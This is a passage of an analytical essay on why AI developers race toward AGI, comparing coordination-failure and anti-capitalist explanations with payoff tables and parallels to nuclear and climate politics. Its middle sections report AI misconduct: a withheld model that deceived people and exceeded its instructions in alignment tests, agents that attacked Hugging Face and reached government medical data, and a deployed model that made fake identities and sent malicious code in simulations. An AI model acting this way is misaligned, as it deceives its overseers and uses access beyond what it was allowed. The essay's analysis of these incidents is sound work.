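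Gebru and Torres trace these ideas to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that its racism, ableism and other prejudices survive in the movement to build AGI, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test, instead of one system meant to do everything.

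The companies' funding history gives their argument some support, since ordinary investors might have waited until there was something to sell. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who spends much of his fortune on reducing the risk of human extinction, invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Sam Bankman-Fried, then effective altruism's richest supporter, put about $500 million into Anthropic before his fraud came to light.

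Transhumanism has a real link to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", also led Britain's Eugenics Society. But people can take up an idea without the prejudices of those who held it before them, so Gebru and Torres need evidence about today's developers as well as this history.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan objects that the label groups together people who want opposite things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of rationalism, wants to halt AI research because he expects AGI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that if AI is delayed, people will die whom it could have saved. Brennan grants that the two share some assumptions, including that AI is among the most important technologies in history. But many people accept one of these ideologies without the rest. Brennan thinks Torres and the longtermists really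 disagree about facts, above all whether AI could soon drive humanity extinct.

The shared assumptions therefore better explain why these people care so much about AGI than why some of them race. They also don't explain competitors from outside this circle. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek says he is aiming for AGI, but he came to it through a Chinese hedge fund.

Karen Hao connects belief more closely to economic power. Her book *Empire of AI* (2025) compares OpenAI and its rivals to colonial empires, which took other people's land and labour and called it a civilising mission. She argues that AI companies take data, water and cheap labour, including the work of Kenyans who sorted violent text for OpenAI. In her account, the companies justify this by promising AGI for everyone and by warning that a worse empire will win if they hold back. She also argues that OpenAI's decision to train ever larger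 models was not inevitable, and that its rivals then followed.

Hao's book overstated the water use of a planned data centre in Chile, relative to that of the surrounding town, by a factor of more than a thousand. She corrected the figure after the blogger Andy Masley pointed out the mistake. The error doesn't affect her account of motives, but it is hard to tell from that account whether belief in the mission causes the expansion or excuses it, because a sincere believer and a cynic using the mission as cover would have acted alike in much of what she describes. She also treats belief in AGI as close to religion, but AI's progress since the book came out has made that belief look more like a forecast.

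### Credit, rank and talent

Scientists raced for credit long before there was money in AI. Darwin had left his theory of natural selection unpublished for twenty years when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him the same idea in June 1858. Within two weeks Darwin's friends had presented both men's work in London, and *On the Origin of Species* came out the next year.

Racing for credit can also make work worse. *Race to the Bottom*, by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, studies biologists who work out the shapes of proteins. More teams competed over the proteins that looked more promising, and they finished faster but with poorer results. The decline in quality was smaller among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. Most of the biologists were academics, so speed can lower quality even where nobody is selling anything.

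OpenAI's founders also wanted status and credit. An undated note from the lawsuit says that OpenAI has "gotta get there first" and that "being the Kings of AI is not so bad". PC Gamer attributes it to Altman, though it reads more like notes of a conversation.

Prestige also attracts researchers, who produce the next success. Musk wrote in February 2016 that OpenAI had to achieve something significant within six to nine months so that "key talent" would take notice, and soon afterwards that without the best people, OpenAI would lose to DeepMind. OpenAI offered its first researchers $175,000 a year and raised the offers by $100,000 the day after its launch, because DeepMind was preparing counteroffers. One founding researcher had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. He and others gave up a lot of money to join a laboratory with an inspiring purpose, so a laboratory that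 loses its reputation for leading the field may have to pay much more to keep its staff.

Competition for rank should be easier to slow by agreement than competition for profit, because if everyone slows down equally, nobody loses their place. But someone who wants to be the one who builds AGI has less reason to accept a long delay, since another generation might get the credit.

### Racers who are content to race

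Perhaps most developers think that disaster is unlikely or that the prize is worth the risk. Some defenders of fast AI development argue that in that case there is no coordination failure. Developers would die in a catastrophe like everyone else and would share in longer lives and greater wealth if things went well, so in this view their private interests already match the public's.

A version of the earlier threshold model shows how much depends on one belief. Suppose the winner of the race gets 100, the loser gets nothing, and each side loses 900 in a disaster. The risk of disaster is the same whether one side races or both do, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. If both pause, each gets 0.

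| Believed chance of disaster | Race alone | Both race | Pause while the rival races | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 60 | 12 | −36 | No trap, since both prefer the race to a pause |
| 8% | 20 | −26 | −72 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −100 | −140 | −180 | Assurance game |

The prize, the rivals and the owners are the same in every row. Below about 5.3 per cent, the developers are content to race. Between that and 10 per cent, each would race even if its rival had stopped, though both would be better off if both stopped. Above 10 per cent, each would stop if it were sure the other would.

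Published estimates cover this whole range. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5 per cent. With these invented payoffs, a researcher who gave the median answer would narrowly prefer the race to a joint pause. In 2025 Musk put the risk of annihilation at 20 per cent, and Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. Andreessen has called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error".

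Surveys of company staff are rarer. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed people who worked on long-term AI risk, including some at OpenAI and DeepMind. The median estimate among the 44 who replied was a 30 per cent chance that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems did not do what people intended. The respondents had chosen to work on AI risk, so their colleagues who were building the models probably worried less.

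If developers disagree about the risk, the one that thinks it lowest can draw the others into a race. Suppose one developer puts the risk at 4 per cent and another puts it at 20 per cent. The first races whatever the second does. The second expects to lose 140 by racing and 180 by watching, so it races too, though it would have preferred that both pause. The first would not want an agreement to pause, because it expects to lose 12 by pausing. Trust and inspections would not help, because the two disagree about the size of the risk.

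Having more developers makes this worse. Suppose that ten could build a dangerous system, that building it would be a mistake, and that each has an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe enough. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 89 per cent. Having more developers also makes it harder for a few mistaken pessimists to block a worthwhile project.

If nobody is trapped in the AI race, as some argue, developers would have little reason to ask for rules that slow everyone down. For years they mostly didn't, but the heads of the biggest American laboratories called for a slower pace in 2026. People who fear AI can also reject a permanent ban and still want a year or two for safety tests, which competition may not allow. Developers who say the danger is small have an obvious interest in believing it.

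### Rivals who were not there

A race can continue after the rival has dropped out, or start when the rival has hardly begun. The Manhattan Project began because physicists feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. In 1942 German officials decided against a full-scale effort to build one, and in November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, where the American bomb was designed, soon afterwards because his reason for being there had gone, but almost nobody else left.

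Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, later testified that its staff had never worked harder to speed up the project than after Germany surrendered. The war with Japan continued, and President Truman wanted a result in time for his meeting with Stalin in July 1945. But Rotblat recalled that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was scientific curiosity, and that some feared leaving would hurt their careers.

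The missile gap of the late 1950s was a Soviet lead that did not exist. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Khrushchev boasted about his missiles, the US Air Force gave high estimates of their number, and Kennedy campaigned on the danger. In September 1961, American intelligence used satellite photographs to cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high. Kennedy's government went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway. The Soviet Union then built up its own force and overtook the Americans around 1970, so the false belief in a gap had helped to start an arms race. The left would add that aircraft companies, generals and a candidate for president all gained from the mistake.

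Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race could do the same. They distinguish the harm this talk does even if nobody is racing, for example by making countries less willing to cooperate, from the dangers of a real race and of somebody winning it.

In an assurance game, speeches about a ruthless enemy can cause a race by lowering trust. Suppose each side will slow down if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If each puts that chance at 60 per cent, both slow down. If the speeches lower the estimate to 40 per cent, both race, and each sees the other racing and concludes that the speeches were right. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would not change what either side does.

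OpenAI's emails show how easily a rival can become an argument for changing course. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a newspaper report on China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this might be "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and set out a path from nonprofit to for-profit company to government project. China's plan was real, but OpenAI's leaders were already discussing the change for other reasons, chiefly the cost of computing.

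Chinese developers are now close behind American ones, so the rivalry has become real. It is hard to tell how much the speeches contributed, because nobody can observe how the past decade would have gone without them.

### Which beliefs attract money

Beliefs might still matter less than they seem to if investors and employers choose who holds power, as competition did among Cohen's factory owners.

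DeepMind and OpenAI are evidence that belief in AGI was an independent cause of the race, since someone had to believe in AGI before anyone could find out that it might be profitable. Their founders started pursuing AGI when most investors and many scientists thought the idea absurd, and much of their early money came from people who shared their hopes or fears.

Selection became stronger as costs rose. In January 2018 Brockman reported that the people he had approached had an "appetite for donations" and a "very large appetite for investments". The same people, with the same beliefs about AGI, would put in far more money if they received a share of the profits.

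The mission also helped with hiring. Musk told Altman that "the whole point" of OpenAI's first announcement was to attract talent, and Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". In a court declaration reported by Fortune (2025), former employee Todor Markov said OpenAI's charter had served as a "smoke screen" to attract and keep idealistic staff. Employers can profit from a belief without having invented it, as Elster said of the prejudice between English and Irish workers. The emails suggest that the founders were partly sincere about the mission.

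But investors haven't selected for confidence that AI is safe. They seem willing to fund people who fear AI, as long as those people intend to build it. They have put billions of dollars into Anthropic, whose chief executive talks about catastrophe more than almost any of his rivals. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product, while promising not to release one until it had built a safe superintelligence.

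Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, under another name, to build superhuman AI, but later decided that nobody knew how to do it safely. The institute now campaigns for a halt and is funded by donations, usually a few million dollars a year. The same selection of people willing to continue happens inside companies, because each resignation over safety, including those of 2026, leaves the decisions to those who stay.

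Money hasn't created the belief that AI is dangerous and that one should build it first, but it has given the people who hold that belief most of the computing power. If one executive raised his estimate of the chance of disaster from 4 to 20 per cent, his company might slow down, unless its investors and staff still put it at 4 per cent and could replace him.

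## How much choice executives have and how much blame

It seems unfair to blame an executive for going fast if the company's investors and staff would replace him for becoming too cautious. Both explanations of the race can lead to this view, but both have followers who reject it.

### Marx's excuse for the capitalist

In the 1867 preface to *Capital*, Marx writes that he doesn't paint the capitalist in rosy colours, but that he treats individuals only as "personifications of economic categories". He adds that his standpoint is less able than any other to hold a person responsible for "relations whose creature he socially remains". A mill owner may rise above those relations in his own mind, but he still has to run the mill under them. Alexander excuses his clothing manufacturer for much the same reason, so Carrigan's complaint that talk of Moloch excuses particular people applies to Marx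 too.

Marx doesn't blame individual capitalists for the existence of capitalism, but he does judge what people do within it. In *Capital*, he ridicules the Oxford economist Nassau Senior, who had argued on the mill owners' behalf that shortening the working day by an hour would wipe out their profit. He also honours Leonard Horner, a factory inspector who spent 26 years enforcing the Factory Acts against the mill owners. Marx says in the preface that he gave those Acts so much space because one nation can learn from another.

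Some people on each side also name culprits. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) reports that the British socialist Richard Seymour calls talk of AI risk a publicity game that "techbros" have played for more than a decade. Couldry, writing in the same magazine, calls capitalism the disease and the reasoning of OpenAI's chief scientist a symptom. Among people who fear a catastrophe, some say everybody is trapped, while Musk blamed Demis Hassabis.

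### Miliband and Poulantzas

Marxists had this argument about the state half a century ago. In *The State in Capitalist Society* (1969), the political scientist Ralph Miliband showed that ministers, senior officials, judges and company directors in Western countries mostly came from the same classes and shared an outlook. He thought this largely explained why governments favoured business. The Greek theorist Nicos Poulantzas replied in *New Left Review* that the state served capital because of its place in a capitalist society, and that officials' backgrounds were less important. He added that the state might even serve capital better when capitalists stayed out of office, since it could then overrule some of them for the good of the rest. Miliband called this "structural super-determinism" and objected that, if the system decided everything, it would make no difference whether fascists or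 constitutional politicians were in power.

Poulantzas did not explain very clearly why officials do what the system needs. The American sociologist Fred Block offered an explanation in 1977. Governments need growth for tax revenue and votes, and investors invest less when they lose confidence, so ministers look after business interests without being asked.

Followers of Miliband would point out that David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, and would expect policy to change with the advisers. Followers of Block would expect even a president with no friends in the industry to hesitate to restrict it, once he saw how much investment depended on data centres. Whether new people would change policy is also a question inside a company, where a new chief executive would inherit the old one's contracts.

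### "If I don't build it, someone worse will"

AI executives often defend themselves by saying that if they stopped, a less careful rival would build the same thing. Philosophers call this a replaceability argument. It can be sound, but only under conditions that its proponents rarely state.

Suppose several developers are already racing and the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent whichever of them wins. A new laboratory with better precautions would have a one in three chance of winning, and the risk would be 10 per cent if it did.

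| | Risk if the newcomer wins | Risk if a rival wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer stays out | – | 20% | 20% |
| Newcomer joins, rivals carry on as before | 10% | 20% | 16.7% |
| Newcomer joins, rivals hurry | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Rivals hurry and the newcomer's standards slip | 15% | 25% | 21.7% |

Joining helps if the newcomer really is safer and adds less than five percentage points to its rivals' risk. If its standards slip and its own risk rises to 15 per cent, that limit falls to 2.5 points. The table also assumes that the rivals would reach the goal on the same date without the newcomer. If the newcomer's staff and discoveries bring the date forward by two years, the world loses two years of safety research, and the table doesn't count that loss.

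The evidence on these conditions is mixed. The gap between American and Chinese models in the US government's tests suggests that safeguards differ between developers. But OpenAI and Anthropic both began as safer alternatives to an existing laboratory, and each gave other developers a reason to speed up. Each developer is also the "someone worse" in a rival's version of the argument. If ten developers each believe they are safer than the typical developer, about half are mistaken.

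The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this kind in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagines a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a hundred beans for lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch. On the next raid, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover answers that if it takes a hundred such acts to cause a noticeable harm, each person has caused a hundredth of it.

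This answers the excuse that one more laboratory adds too little to the race to matter, but not the excuse that somebody else would take the laboratory's place. If another bandit were ready to replace each of the hundred, the villagers would lose their lunch whoever went home. Glover judged actions mainly by their results, and he accepted that the second excuse could sometimes hold. He also thought that people who use it overlook their influence on others, since a refusal can encourage more refusals and a respectable recruit makes the work respectable.

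Even a sound replaceability argument excuses a developer only for being in the race, not for how it behaves there. OpenAI might have been right that a worse company would otherwise lead and still be to blame for taking a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic tried to limit its own choices in advance. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels, and required stricter precautions at each higher level. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to take those precautions. The policy allowed one exception, for an emergency in which a rogue state or similar actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

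The company then loosened the promise in stages. In October 2024 it added a footnote to the second version of the policy, stating that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because it would then add little to the total risk. Glover's bandit makes the same excuse, though Anthropic said it would also admit the overall danger and press the US government to act. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its third level of precautions to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. About a week later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it put under that level.

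In February 2026 the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to pause even if competitors did not. Anthropic now promised to delay development only if it was ahead in the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

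Supporters of the coordination account can cite this as a very clear example. Anthropic had hoped that its rivals would make similar promises. Several published safety frameworks of their own, but none agreed to a joint pause. The left can point out that Anthropic had raised $30 billion from investors earlier the same month. Neither account shows that Anthropic had no choice. It had never announced a pause under the policy, so it gave up the promise before finding out how keeping it would affect the company.

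In the same month, Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. That put only one customer at risk, though an important one, whereas a long pause might have made Anthropic fall behind the other leading companies. It seems Anthropic could keep its principles when they reduced its revenue, but not when they threatened its position in the race.

In 2023 OpenAI promised to give a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. Tech Brew, citing an investigation by the *New Yorker*, reports that the team got only 1 or 2 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic were under similar pressure and both ended up far from what they had promised, but Anthropic published its changes and the reasons for them. Competition can explain why a promise became hard to keep, but not why a company didn't tell anyone it was breaking it.

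### GPT-6.1 Astra and the delayed share sale

The best evidence that leaders have some choice is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release it in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). According to Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), the model did badly in alignment tests, where it deceived people more than earlier models did and was more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task. OpenAI said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

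The decision became public the day before OpenAI's annual event for software developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson considers the theory that the company was only trying to excite investors, but notes that investors were reacting badly to talk of danger. OpenAI had also recently paused the development of other models over similar concerns.

But the harm to OpenAI was limited. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two further GPT-6 models the week before, so its customers already had something new. OpenAI kept the base model of GPT-6.1 to develop further versions, and it released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, at most seven weeks after the date it had planned for GPT-6.1. That delay was shorter than the American leaders' lead of about three months over the best Chinese open-weight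 model. So a leading company can apparently delay a release by several weeks for safety without disaster, although executives sometimes talk as if they could not. This case does not show whether a company could safely delay for a year.

Jackson gives OpenAI credit but worries that the decision was OpenAI's to make. A trailing company such as Meta has a stronger incentive to release a doubtful model, and no law would stop it. On the day the news broke, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had created fake identities and sent malicious code to open-source projects more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Withdrawing a model that customers rely on would cost a company far more than cancelling one that nobody has used.

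OpenAI had also delayed going public. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that on 11 September Altman ruled out a public offering in 2026, saying it would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety". He said the company had kept its complicated nonprofit structure for moments like this one, when it might have to act against its shareholders' interests. But OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay in June, when its main worry was the market, because shares in Musk's SpaceX had jumped after their first sale and then fallen sharply.

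Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, notes that investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI and would now wait longer to get it out. They tolerated the delay, so a private company's backers can be patient about when they get a return, even if they insist on how large it is. But postponing a share sale doesn't slow research, and OpenAI still has to raise the money another way.

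OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 seventeen days after Altman had ruled out going public that year. This also makes the cancellation a weaker reply to Couldry's doubts about companies that are about to go public.

### Two resignations

Employees have more freedom than their chief executives, because they can leave without bringing the company down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and left the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was real but inadequate given the pressure they were under. In his view, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He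 also thought that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, but he stayed in his job. He and Coxon had similar beliefs about the danger and worked at the same company under the same competitive pressure, yet they made opposite decisions, so neither coordination failure nor capitalism can have determined what each did. Hubinger's choice is defensible, because someone working on AI safety has a better replaceability argument than someone working on AI capabilities.

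Anthropic could presumably hire another researcher to do Coxon's work, but a replacement could not have had the same effect as his resignation. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight. Within four days Altman had told his staff that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work, and Amodei had called for the whole industry to do so. The resignation was not the only cause, since Pachocki had published his own warning two days earlier and the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed many people. But Altman referred to that week's alarm when he postponed the share sale.

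David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He blamed the company's culture more than a missing rule. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him as saying that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", but that a company rushing from launch to launch could not take enough care. OpenAI had always released its models, watched what went wrong and fixed it, and he thought the mistakes were becoming too serious for that approach. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security and working more with outside testers.

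Robinson wants AI companies to have several layers of backup, as nuclear power stations do, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. The history of American nuclear power suggests that this kind of safety culture needs outside support. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because another accident anywhere could have closed them all. The institute gives its ratings to each company's chief executive, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. Managers became more careful partly because they could now lose money and standing among their peers if they were careless.

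### When blame helps

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argues that people can be responsible for an injustice even when they do not act freely. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother who faces homelessness after a developer buys her building. The landlords and agents all follow the ordinary rules, and some are kind to her. Young blames only people who do some identifiable wrong. But she holds that everyone whose ordinary conduct contributes to the injustice shares a different responsibility, which is to work with others to change it. Those with more power and more to gain from the present arrangement have to do more.

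By this standard, an AI executive has to use his influence to make it possible for everyone to stop, but he doesn't have to stop alone. Executives have used their influence in very different ways. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI regulation, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a large donor to a political fund that fights state AI laws. Competition between the companies didn't require either gift.

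Young thought that public blame mostly makes people defensive and starts arguments about who was worse. Martha Nussbaum, in her foreword to Young's book, replies that responsibility for the future becomes guilt when people fail to act on it. If someone had a duty to help change a system and has done nothing ten years later, we can fairly blame him for those years. Her argument could apply to OpenAI's founders, who were writing to one another about the dangers of AGI in 2015.

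It seems fairest to blame executives for the choices that competition leaves open to them. When OpenAI's agents got into Australian government medical data, the company apparently didn't tell officials for weeks, according to Jackson. Telling them sooner would have been embarrassing, but it wouldn't have given any rival a lead. The case for blaming OpenAI is therefore much stronger for this delay than for training another model.

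Blame puts pressure on executives by making some choices less attractive, and it can push them toward caution or away from it. The users who threatened to leave OpenAI were punishing it for being careful. Blame can also discourage candour, which is why American regulators have waived most penalties since 1976 for pilots who promptly report their own unintended mistakes. AI companies that expect outrage at every incident they disclose have a reason to disclose fewer, unless the law requires them to report.

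Blame most easily becomes a distraction when people argue about motives. The AI researcher Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, thinks that sincere worry and self-interest are so tangled in Amodei, as in most people, that sorting good developers from bad ones misses how competition pushes anyone off balance. Some on the left make a different mistake by treating every warning from inside the industry as advertising. Jacobin argues against demonising whistleblowers and calls for unions and governments to confront the dangers together. Coxon's warning would be just as true or false if he had made it for money. A law requiring outside approval before release would bind sincere and cynical executives alike, so lawmakers would not need to tell them apart.

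## The same argument in climate politics

Laws that bind everybody may be hard to get because governments fear one another, or because rich owners oppose such laws at home. The main dispute in climate politics is also between these two explanations. Some people think that countries keep burning fossil fuels because none wants to pay for cuts while others make none. Others blame the companies that profit from coal, oil and gas. Climate treaties have given researchers a long record of what governments did when one of them stopped cooperating, which the AI debate doesn't have.

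### Hardin's pasture and Nordhaus's club

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) imagined a pasture open to every herdsman. Each herdsman keeps the whole profit from an extra animal but bears only a small share of the damage to the grass, so they all add animals until the pasture is ruined. They face the same problem as Alexander's fish farmers.

Hardin wanted people to escape the tragedy of the commons through private property or through laws and taxes they had agreed to, which he called "mutual coercion". His main concern was population, and he wanted to end the freedom to have as many children as one liked. He also noticed that private property protects a pasture but encourages pollution, because a factory owner whose land runs to the middle of a stream thinks he has a right to muddy the water.

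The atmosphere is a shared resource, like the pasture. Keohane and David Victor (2016) call the structure of the climate problem "malign" because a country pays for its own emissions cuts while the whole world shares the benefit. A country that benefits from other countries' cuts without making its own is a free rider.

Suppose there are ten identical countries, and each unit of emissions that any of them cuts is worth 1 to every country. Cutting *a* units costs a country *a*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. A country that considers only itself cuts one unit, because the next would cost it more than the 1 it gains. If the ten act together, each unit is worth 10 to the group, so each country should cut ten.

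| | Benefit to the country | Cost to it | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country cuts 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Every country cuts 10 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| The others cut 10, this one cuts 1 | 91 | 0.5 | 90.5 |

All ten countries do much better together, but each would do better still by leaving. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club to solve this problem. Members would charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put a tariff on all imports from non-members. In the example, a tariff that cost a leaver more than 40.5 would keep all ten in. Nordhaus simulated a world of fifteen regions and found that cooperation collapsed without a penalty, while a modest tariff produced a large club. *Will leading by example help in mitigating climate change?* (2017) concludes that a leading country's example won't increase cuts elsewhere, and also recommends clubs with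 sanctions.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that a commons can survive without a state to run it or private owners to divide it up. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she describes the Swiss village of Törbel, which has had written rules for its shared alpine meadows since the fifteenth century. No villager may graze more cows there in summer than he can feed through the winter. Farmers around Valencia have shared irrigation water for centuries, and a court of their own elected members hears disputes every Thursday. The arrangements that lasted had clear rules about who could use the resource, monitors who answered to the users, and mild penalties for a first offence.

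Unlike Hardin's herdsmen, Ostrom's villagers talk to one another. But she studied only groups of 50 to 15,000 people, and some of those failed. Fishermen at Bodrum in Turkey, for example, overfished their waters after trawlers and charter boats crowded in. Ostrom's evidence shows that people can escape a multipolar trap when they know one another, can see who is cheating and can keep newcomers out.

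### Why British mills turned to coal

Naomi Klein's *This Changes Everything: Capitalism vs. the Climate* (2014) blames a particular kind of capitalism, more than a lack of trust between countries, for the failure to act on climate change. Scientists' warnings reached the public in the late 1980s, just as governments were privatising industries, cutting taxes and opening up trade. Climate policy needed public investment and strict regulation, which this programme ruled out. One of her examples is the Canadian province of Ontario, which in 2009 offered good prices for renewable power to producers who bought enough of their equipment locally. Japan and the European Union complained, and the World Trade Organization ruled against the local-purchase condition. Ontario could still pay for clean power, but Klein argues that the policy was popular because of the local jobs.

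The historian Andreas Malm looks for the cause much earlier, in Britain's change from water to steam power. In *The Origins of Fossil Capital*, Malm (2013) argues that Britain's growing industry had not run out of water power, contrary to the usual explanation for the change. A study of eleven rivers in the English textile districts found that mills in 1838 used at most 7.2 per cent of the power in any of them. In 1840, a horsepower cost a cotton mill about £59 from water and £86 from steam.

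Malm thinks owners chose steam because it gave them more control over workers. The best waterfalls were in the countryside, where an owner had to build a village and persuade people to move there. If he dismissed them for striking, he had to find replacements. In Manchester, the spinning firm McConnel & Kennedy boasted that it replaced anyone who hadn't appeared by nine on Monday morning. The engineer Robert Thom built a system of reservoirs and waterfalls at Greenock in Scotland, but in 1834 about thirty of its sites still had no tenant. Manufacturers were building steam mills in nearby Glasgow instead, although power there cost nearly seven times as much.

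The Factory Acts increased steam's advantage. When a river ran low, owners of water mills sent their workers home and made them work longer on other days. The Act of 1833 allowed water mills only an extra half-hour a day to make up lost time. A steam mill could make up for shorter hours by running its engine faster, so it lost little output. Families with large water mills, such as the Gregs and the Ashworths, therefore led the opposition to shorter hours. The law applied to every mill in Britain but reduced the value of some owners' property much more than others'.

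Malm also found a coordination failure. In the 1820s and 1830s, engineers planned large reservoirs to increase the power of rivers in Lancashire, including the Irwell. In *Fleeing the Flowing Commons*, Malm (2014) concludes that the plans failed because mill owners would have had to share the cost, coordinate their use of water and submit to planning. Competing firms could not manage this, but each could buy a steam engine on its own.

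Jonell, Jones and colleagues (2024) dispute part of Malm's account in *Limited waterpower contributed to rise of steam power in British “Cottonopolis”*. Using a map of more than 26,000 mill sites and modern data on rivers and historical climate, they estimated less than half as much water power as the earlier study had. Most counties still used under 2 per cent of their water power, but textile mills in the Mersey Basin, around Manchester, used an average of up to 26 per cent. Mills on the most crowded tributaries needed far more power than the water could supply, according to the University of Glasgow's *Water scarcity drove steam power adoption during Industrial Revolution, new research suggests*.

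Mills around Manchester were also short of water, which weakens Malm's claim that control over workers drove the switch to steam. But the shortage makes his story of the reservoirs more important. Owners there had plenty of workers and could have built reservoirs together, and instead they bought engines separately. Both explanations may be necessary, since the search for obedient workers explains why owners left the countryside and the failure to cooperate explains why they burned coal in the towns.

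### The Soviet record

Soviet environmental damage is a test of Klein's and Malm's arguments, because Soviet planners did not answer to shareholders. In 1990 the Soviet Union emitted about 13 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person, compared with about 10 in Britain, although Soviet citizens were much poorer.

Soviet whaling fleets reported killing 2,710 humpback whales in the southern oceans after the Second World War. In the 1990s, Soviet biologists revealed that the true figure was more than 48,000. Crews earned bonuses for exceeding state plan targets, whether or not anybody wanted the products. Soviet ships also competed with Japanese and Norwegian ships for whales that nobody owned, so Hardin's account explains some of the overhunting. Most of the cheating ended after 1972, when international observers began to sail with the fleets.

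Hardin's account cannot explain what happened to the Aral Sea. From the 1960s, Soviet planners diverted its two main rivers to irrigate cotton, and by 2007 the sea had shrunk to about a tenth of its former area. A single state owned the rivers, the fishing ports and the cotton fields, so it had no domestic rivals and no commons that outsiders could ruin. Its planners valued the cotton more than the fish. The people who lived by fishing lost their work and could not vote the planners out.

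Klein grants that communist states did enormous damage. She blames "extractivism", a habit of taking from nature without giving anything back, which she finds on the left as well as the right. This makes her explanation more accurate, but it also makes capitalism only one form of the problem. The Soviet record is a weaker objection to Malm's history, because he explains how the first fossil-fuel economy arose, and the Soviet Union copied its industry from countries that already had one. It does count against inferring from his history that ending private ownership would be enough to end the use of coal.

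### Do governments wait for one another?

If fear of free riders holds climate policy back, governments should match their efforts to those of other governments and do little until a treaty controls free riding. The political scientists Aklin and Mildenberger tested both predictions in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2018; published in *Global Environmental Politics* in 2020), using policy data, archives and interviews with officials. They found that governments adopted climate policies whatever others did, and whether or not such a treaty existed.

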